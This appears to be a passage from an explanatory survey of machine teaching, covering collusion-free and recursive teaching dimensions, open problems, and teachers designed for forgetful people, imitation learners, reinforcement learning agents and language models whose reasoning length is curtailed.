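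Freedom to choose the preferences also brings back the danger of collusion, in which the teacher and learner prearrange a code such as "item five means hypothesis five". In 1996, Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed a rule against this: a learner who has settled on a hypothesis must keep it as long as further examples agree with it. Suppose hypotheses five and seven give the same labels to items five and seven. Under the code, a learner who sees item five settles on hypothesis five, and a learner who sees item seven settles on hypothesis seven. If each then sees the other item, the rule requires each to keep its hypothesis. But both have now seen the same examples, and a learner who takes in all its examples as one batch can reach only one hypothesis from them, so the code breaks the rule.

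No-clash teaching excludes exactly this situation. The teacher assigns a teaching set to each hypothesis, and no two hypotheses may each be consistent with the other's set. Among batch models that obey the rule of Goldman and Mathias, it needs the fewest examples. It can do better than any fixed ranking, as a class with all four labelings of two items shows:

- "First item negative" teaches the hypothesis that both are negative.
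- "Second item positive" teaches that only the second is positive.
- "First item positive" teaches that both are positive.
- "Second item negative" teaches that only the first is positive.

Each example fits two hypotheses, so one example can teach a hypothesis only if the learner prefers it to the other one that fits. The preferences this requires are circular, so no fixed ranking can produce them, and under a fixed ranking some hypothesis takes two examples to teach. Mansouri and colleagues proved that no-clash teaching corresponds to preferences that depend on the version space but not on the learner's current hypothesis.

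The table compares the models by the best reported bounds for a class of VC dimension d and by the number of examples needed to teach one small class, named after the computer scientist Manfred Warmuth. Warmuth's class has VC dimension 2 and consists of ten hypotheses over five items arranged in a ring. Five hypotheses label two neighboring items positive, and the other five label such a pair and the item opposite it positive.

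| Model | What preferences may depend on | Bound on the teaching dimension | Examples for Warmuth's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | nothing | none in terms of d | 3 |
| Recursive or preference-based | a fixed ranking | order d² | 3 |
| No-clash | version space | order d² | 2 |
| Local | current hypothesis | order d² | 2 |
| Local with version space | both | d | 1 |

The local model is the one Chen and colleagues studied, except that the designer now chooses the preferences. Neither the local model nor the no-clash model always needs fewer examples. For the class of all possible labelings of seven items, no-clash teaching needs at least four examples and local teaching at most three, but for some other classes no-clash teaching needs fewer.

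### How the linear bound works

The bound of d in the last row was new. To prove it, Mansouri and colleagues give a procedure for building a suitable learner. They first choose a set of items that distinguishes all the hypotheses but would not if any item were removed. Then, for each item in turn, they group the hypotheses that disagree with the current hypothesis h on that item and that each differ from some other hypothesis on that item alone. They set the group aside, drop the item and continue. At the end only h is left, and every other hypothesis belongs to exactly one of the groups.

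Because of the twins, each group is simpler than the whole class. If a group can label some set of items in every possible way, the group and its twins together can label that set plus one more item in every possible way. The group's VC dimension is therefore at least one lower than the class's.

The groups determine the learner's preferences. When the teacher shows a group's item with the label that contradicts h, the learner moves to a particular member of that group. The procedure then repeats inside that group, with that member as the current hypothesis. Each example lowers the VC dimension by at least one, so after at most d examples only the target remains in the group.

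This procedure can produce a learner that changes more labels than necessary, as Warmuth's class shows. The class has five items, numbered 1 to 5 around a ring. Suppose the learner starts with the hypothesis that only items 1 and 2 are positive, and the teacher shows that item 1 is negative. Five hypotheses still fit, but only "3 and 4" can be turned into another hypothesis in the class, "1, 3 and 4", by changing the label of item 1 alone. If the procedure takes item 1 first, the learner must switch to "3 and 4", which changes four of the five labels. A learner who preferred small changes would switch to "2 and 3", which changes two.

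The linear bound therefore describes a learner designed to be easy to teach, whose preference function the teacher knows. Nobody has observed such preferences in people, and the people in the rectangle study tended to make small changes. The bound relies on the learner's memory of its current hypothesis, but the teacher doesn't need to watch the learner. The constructed preferences contain no ties, so a teacher who knows the starting hypothesis can predict every move.

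It is also debatable whether this family of models excludes collusion. Mansouri and colleagues extend the rule to sequences by requiring that a learner with a single most preferred hypothesis keep it while later examples agree. Under this rule, their best preference function teaches every hypothesis in Warmuth's class with one example. Five items with two possible labels each give ten labeled examples, and the function pairs each example with a different one of the ten hypotheses. For instance, "item 1 is positive" stands for "1 and 2", and "item 3 is negative" stands for "1, 2 and 4". Each of these hypotheses fits the other's example, which no-clash teaching forbids. The sequential rule allows it because a learner who sees both examples keeps the hypothesis it reached first. This pairing looks much like the code that the original rule was meant to exclude.

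Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand collusion in sequential teaching well, but they show that their rule prevents the most extreme codes. For the class of all labelings of d items, teaching with any preference function that obeys the rule takes at least on the order of d/log d examples.

In *On Batch Teaching with Sample Complexity Bounded by VCD* (2022), Mansouri, Simon, Singla and Zilles obtained the first bound of d for a batch model. Their measure, STDmin, accounts for how important an example is for a hypothesis. It does not obey the rule of Goldman and Mathias, which they argued may be unsuitable for some applications, and they proposed three other properties that a teaching measure should have. The result leaves open whether the same bound can be obtained for batch models that obey the rule.

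### Open problems in late 2026

The best general upper bound on the recursive teaching dimension is still of order d², where d is the VC dimension. Simon (2025), in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs*, describes the conjecture that some constant times d is always enough. The constant would have to be at least 5/3, because one known class has a recursive teaching dimension 5/3 times its VC dimension. Simon confirmed the conjecture for two families of classes built from graphs, in which the recursive teaching dimension equals the VC dimension or is one less.

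The corresponding question for no-clash teaching is whether d examples are always enough, with no constant. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, still listed it as open in October. They studied closed neighborhoods, meaning a point in a graph and the points directly connected to it. They proved that two examples are enough for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines. The previous bound was five, from Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026), in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*. Any finite class can be represented by selected closed neighborhoods in some graph, though not necessarily a planar one, so the general question can also be studied using graphs.

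Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, announced a proof for all finite classes, but it contains an error. Their method finds d labeled items that fit only one hypothesis, where d is the VC dimension, uses them as that hypothesis's teaching set, removes the hypothesis and repeats. They argue that such a set always exists. But in Warmuth's class, where d is 2, each of the 40 ways to choose and label two items fits two or three hypotheses, so the method cannot start. If the method worked in general, it would also prove that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, but in Warmuth's class the recursive teaching dimension is 3 and the VC dimension is 2. The inequality that Liu and Li wanted to prove may still be true, and it holds for Warmuth's class, where no-clash teaching takes two examples.

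There has been more progress on the related problem of sample compression, which is to store a few examples from a labeled sample and recover all the other labels from them. According to Simon, progress on either this problem or recursive teaching is likely to bring progress on the other. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that on the order of d² log² d examples, plus a few extra bits of information, are enough for every class of VC dimension d. An AI system at Google found the proof autonomously. The previous bound that depended only on d, from 2016, was exponential. The conjecture that order d examples suffice remains open. The new proof does not directly improve the bound for recursive teaching, where the teacher can tailor the order of the hypotheses to the class and choose from all items, while a compression scheme can use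 only the items in its sample.

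## Does the approach work for learners that forget, imitate or learn by trial and error?

The learners in Chen and colleagues' theory remember every example and only have to find a rule for labeling things. Singla's group has also designed teachers for people who forget, programs that imitate demonstrations, and agents that learn by trial and error. These teachers make different choices, such as which flashcard to repeat or which task to set next, and need different amounts of information about the learner.

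### Flashcards for people who forget

In *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner*, Hunziker, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied how a teacher should choose which flashcard to show at each of a limited number of steps. After seeing each card, the learner tries to recall the answer, and the teacher then reveals it.

The learner model is half-life regression, which Burr Settles and Brendan Meeder published in 2016. If the learner last saw a card Δ steps ago, then

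recall probability = 2^(−Δ/h), where h = 2^(a·n₊ + b·n₋ + c).

The half-life h is the number of steps after which the recall probability falls to one half. It starts at 2^c steps. Each of the learner's n₊ correct recalls of a card multiplies it by 2^a, and each of the n₋ failures, after which the learner sees the right answer, multiplies it by 2^b. In an app that taught people to recognize animals, Hunziker and colleagues used a = 10 and b = 5 for common species, a = 3 and b = 1.5 for rare ones, and c = 0 for both. After one failed attempt, a common species has a half-life of 32 steps and a rare one less than three.

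The teacher tries to maximize the average recall probability over all cards and the whole session. At each step, it greedily shows the card that would add most to the sum of recall probabilities over the remaining steps. It then observes the answer and updates that card's half-life.

Suppose 14 steps remain and the learner has never seen either of two species, one common and one rare. If the learner fails on the common species and sees the answer, its probabilities of recalling that species over the remaining steps add up to about 11.9. For the rare species they add up to 3.5, so the greedy teacher starts with the common one. Now suppose the learner failed on both species four steps ago, and ten steps remain. Repeating the common species would add 1.8 to its total and repeating the rare one would add 5.9, so the teacher repeats the rare one.

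Finding the best schedule is NP-hard in general, and the diminishing returns that make STRICT's greedy choices safe do not hold here. A card can be worth more later in the session than it is now. Hunziker and colleagues therefore use two numbers to describe how far the problem departs from the ideal case. The first, γ, is the smallest ratio between a card's gain now and its gain later. The second, ω, measures how much of the value of the cards shown so far later cards can cancel. The greedy teacher achieves at least

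(1/ω) × (1 − e^(−γω))

of the best possible value. This is 63% if both numbers are 1, and 39% if γ drops to 0.5. Calculating γ and ω exactly is as hard as finding the best schedule, but the teacher can quickly compute bounds on them if a = b. Another theorem guarantees high recall for learners with strong enough memories, again if a = b. None of the settings in the experiments has a = b, so the evidence for the method there comes from the experiments themselves.

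Hunziker and colleagues recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk to learn German words and 320 to learn animal species. In a session of about 25 minutes, each person took a quiz on 15 items, studied flashcards for 40 steps and took the quiz again. The researchers compared the greedy teacher with three others. One always showed the card that the person was least likely to recall according to the same memory model, one went through the cards in a fixed rotation, and one picked cards at random. The table gives the average gain between the two quizzes in percentage points. Singla reported the figures for rare species in the 2019 lecture.

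| Material | Greedy | Lowest recall | Rotation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German words | 57.2 | 48.7 | 46.2 | 46.7 |
| All species | 47.5 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Rare species | 76.6 | 66.8 | 60.1 | 39.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the greedy teacher and the lowest-recall teacher, because they used the same memory model and differed only in how they chose cards. The greedy teacher's lead was statistically significant for the species (p = 0.0017) but not for the German words (p = 0.065). These tests treat every answer as independent, but one person's 15 answers are likely to be correlated, so the p-values are probably too small. Most of the benefit came from the rare species, since many people already knew the common ones.

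The researchers chose the values of a and b by hand instead of fitting them to people's memory. For the German words they used a = 6 and b = 2 throughout, because a teacher with these values had done well with simulated learners whose true values were higher or lower. The teacher seems to work with rough guesses about how fast people forget. The sessions lasted 25 minutes, which is too short to test whether the exponential curve suits longer periods.

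Zhou, Nelakurthi and He (2018), in *Unlearn What You Have Learned*, brought forgetting into the crowd-teaching problem that Singla and colleagues had studied in 2014. They model the worker as adjusting a linear boundary after each example:

v_t = β × v_(t−1) + g_t, and w_t = w_(t−1) − η × v_t.

Here w is the boundary, g_t is the correction from the latest example, and η is the learning rate. The weight of each older correction is multiplied by β at each step, so a learner with β = 0.75 effectively remembers about four examples. The teacher estimates the boundary from the learner's answers and picks the example that should move the boundary closest to the target.

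Unlike Hunziker and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues first measured each person's memory, by asking people to put shuffled images back in order. They then taught 58 graduate students to tell wild animals from domestic ones, using cats for 30 students and members of the dog family for 28. Of the four teachers compared, theirs produced the largest improvement in both groups and the only improvement on cats. But each teacher had only seven or eight students per group. Their teacher also showed 20, 30 or 40 images depending on the student's memory, while the others always showed 30, so the number of images may account for some of the difference.

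### Demonstrations for learners that imitate

A driving instructor can demonstrate good driving more easily than write down everything that makes it good. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches such demonstrations, infers a reward function that would explain them, and then works out how to earn that reward. The learner behaves according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation.

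In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) asked which demonstrations a teacher should give, and in what order. Their learner scores each situation by adding up weighted features, such as the presence of grass or another car. After each demonstration, it compares the features along the teacher's route with those it would have met from the same starting point. It then raises the weights of features the teacher met more often and lowers those of features the teacher avoided.

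The researchers designed two teachers. The "omniscient" teacher has access to the learner's current weights, learning rate and update rule, so it can calculate the effect of any demonstration in advance. It picks the one that will bring the weights closest to the target weights. To get the learner's expected reward within ε of its own, it needs a number of demonstrations that grows only with log(1/ε), so each further digit of accuracy takes about the same number of extra demonstrations. This guarantee requires a rich enough choice of demonstrations, because the teacher can show only its own good driving, not routes invented to suit the learner. The learner's reward function must also be flexible enough to produce nearly the right policy.

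The "blackbox" teacher has no access to the learner's weights or update rule. Every few steps it tests the learner by having it drive from each starting point. It then gives the demonstration for which the learner's and teacher's total rewards differ most. If the learner hits pedestrians (a penalty of 10 each) and drives over grass (0.5 a cell), this teacher will usually first teach it to avoid pedestrians.

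Kamalaruban and colleagues tried both teachers in a simple driving simulator with 40 lanes of eight types. The simulated learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones, but still had to learn to avoid grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of a carpool lane. Averaged over ten runs, the omniscient teacher brought the learner's weights to the target fastest, and the blackbox teacher was much faster than one that chose demonstrations at random. On the carpool lane, the blackbox teacher closed the gap in reward faster than the omniscient one because it targets that gap directly.

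The blackbox teacher failed when the learner could not represent the lesson. In a second experiment, driving in the reserved lane added one point to the reward unless police were present, in which case it subtracted five. A learner that only adds up separate features cannot express this exception. The blackbox teacher measured a large gap in reward on these lanes and kept demonstrating them, although the learner made no progress. The learner ended up worse overall than one taught with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared when the researchers gave the learner a more flexible reward function. Regular testing can make up for not knowing how the learner updates, but this teacher had no way to recognize a lesson that the learner could not represent.

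*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) addressed a related mismatch, in which the learner does not see all the features that matter to the teacher. The teacher first explains the most important missing features, then gives demonstrations. In *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021), Yengera, Devidze and colleagues removed the need to know the update rule while keeping a comparable guarantee. Their teacher chooses the demonstration whose actions are most likely under its own policy relative to the learner's, so it still has to know the learner's current policy. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023), the teacher sees only examples of the learner's behavior and infers the learner's current reward function from them.

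### Tasks for learners that work by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards it receives. The teacher only chooses the next task and gives no answers. An agent learns little from a task it always fails, because it never receives a reward, and little from one it has already mastered. Educational psychologists call the range in between the zone of proximal development.

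Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this idea into a formula. Let p(s) be the agent's current probability of solving task s, and p\*(s) the probability that the best possible policy would solve it. The teacher picks the task with the highest value of

p(s) × (p\*(s) − p(s)).

Suppose the best policy would solve each of three tasks every time, and the agent now solves them 5%, 50% and 90% of the time. Their scores are 0.0475, 0.25 and 0.09, so the teacher picks the second task.

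Tzannetos and colleagues derived the rule from a very simple learner that chooses between two actions in each task. Practice on one task doesn't affect the others. For this learner, the expected progress from one attempt is 2η × p × (1 − p/p\*), where η is the learning rate. If every task is fully solvable, this quantity ranks tasks in the same order as the formula.

In practice neither probability is available, so the teacher sets p\* to 1 for every task and estimates p with the critic, a part of many agents that already predicts how much reward they will get. It also draws tasks at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score), so that errors in the estimates matter less. With β = 20, it would pick the three tasks above about 2%, 94% and 4% of the time.

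Setting p\* to 1 can make the teacher choose tasks poorly when success on some of them depends partly on luck. If even the best policy solves a task only half the time, an agent that succeeds half the time cannot improve, yet the task gets the highest possible score. Tzannetos and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of p\* can be poor, for instance when no task is solvable more than half the time.

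They tested the method in five simulated environments. In one, the agent steers a point through a gate to a goal. In another, based on the educational programming language Karel, the agent rearranges a grid using six basic commands. The table shows the share of tasks solved after half a million and after one million training steps. SPDL and PLR are earlier methods for choosing tasks.

| Teacher | Gate, 0.5 million | Gate, 1 million | Karel, 0.5 million | Karel, 1 million |
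|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal curriculum | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| PLR | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| SPDL | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Random tasks | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Mostly easy tasks | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Mostly hard tasks | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both halves of the formula matter, since teachers that favored only easy or only hard tasks did much worse on Karel. The proximal curriculum's advantage over the best earlier methods is less certain. After a million steps, its lead over PLR was two points on the gate task and one on Karel, well within the margins of error. Its lead on the gate task was larger halfway through training, but the margins of error still overlapped.

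Better information about the learner helped, but collecting it took many more steps. A version of the teacher that measured p by having the agent attempt the tasks reached 0.84 on the gate task and 0.76 on Karel. Including these attempts, it used 17 million steps on the gate task and 34 million on Karel, compared with one million for the version that relied on the critic.

A main purpose of a curriculum is to use some tasks as preparation for others, which conflicts with the assumption that tasks do not affect one another. In a general criticism of this kind, *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that always picking the task with the greatest expected improvement is optimal if all tasks are equally important and practice on one changes neither performance on the others nor how well the agent will learn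 later. In real agents, practice usually has both effects, because a single network handles all the tasks.

Before training began, Pappalardo and colleagues asked a language model which tasks were likely to help with which others. They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. When the aim was to master one particular goal, their agent made substantial progress on goals where choosing tasks by recent improvement had achieved little or nothing. When all goals counted equally, the gains were modest for some types of agent and larger and lasting for others. The comparison was with a different rule from the proximal curriculum, so it does not show how much that method loses by treating tasks separately. In 2024, Singla's group published a version of the proximal curriculum that accounts for correlations between tasks.

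### Shortening a language model's reasoning

Language models often solve a problem better if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, but this text takes time to produce. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) trained models to answer math questions within a strict length limit. The model gets a reward only if the answer is correct and short enough. If the final limit applies from the start, the model almost never earns a reward, so it has little to learn from.

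Their teacher therefore starts with a generous limit and tightens it as the model improves. For each question, it sets the limit as close to the final one as it can while the model still succeeds at least half the time. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, and its five correct answers use 40, 60, 90, 120 and 150 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The teacher sets the limit at 120, so that four of the eight answers earn a reward. It lowers the limit as the answers get shorter. If the model succeeds less than half the time even without a limit, the teacher uses that lower success rate as its target instead.

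The theoretical argument for this uses a tree in which an agent must turn left at every one of H forks. An agent that guesses needs about 2^H attempts to succeed once. With limits that tighten step by step, the required number of attempts grows only with H³. For 20 forks, guessing takes about a million attempts, while the theorem's formula gives about 12,400 at 95% confidence. The comparison somewhat favors the curriculum, because the theorem only ensures that the agent turns left about 90% of the time at each fork. An agent that just meets this standard would complete the whole path in about one attempt in seven.

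Tzannetos and colleagues trained two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and MetaMath-Llemma-7B, on two sets of school math problems, SVAMP and GSM8K. In every comparison, their method had higher accuracy within the length limit than the other methods, which included random limits, a fixed schedule of shrinking limits and a reward that penalized length without a strict cut-off. The table gives results on SVAMP for the Qwen model running on an Apple M1 Pro.

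| Training | Tokens per answer | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Accuracy within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 7.5 | 77% | 0% |
| None, told to give only the answer | 104 | 5.6 | 60% | 9% |
| No length limit | 121 | 8.1 | 91% | 0% |
| Final limit from the start | 5 | 0.6 | 61% | 61% |
| Gradually tighter limit | 3 | 0.6 | 74% | 74% |

Tightening the limit gradually gave accuracy 13 points higher than imposing it at once. Tzannetos and colleagues emphasize that the model became about 12 times faster while its accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%. However, training without a limit raised the same model's accuracy to 91%, 17 points higher than with the short answers. At three tokens, the model had also almost entirely stopped writing out its reasoning. On GSM8K, where the problems are harder, trained models still wrote brief calculations such as "100\*.7=70" for a 30% discount on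 a $100 bill.

This teacher needs much less information about its learner than the flashcard teacher does. It tracks only whether the model's recent answers were correct and how long they were, and uses no theory of how the model learns. This information is easy to collect from a language model, which can answer the same question hundreds of times without fatigue.

### Students learning to program

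In a 2019 lecture, Singla described a programming tutor in the same terms as the driving simulator, with the student's current code as the situation and each permitted edit as an action. According to the publication list at MPI-SWS, his group took this up between 2020 and 2022 with papers on generating new exercises for block-based programming, learning when to give which hint, and using newly generated tasks as pop quizzes. A teacher that generates exercises is not limited to a fixed pool of examples, but it still has to judge what a particular student needs. A 2022 paper by Singla and Theodoropoulos addressed this by generating the attempts a student would make as well as correct solutions. This learner model predicts what a student will write, whereas the flashcard and driving models predict how a learner will change after a lesson.
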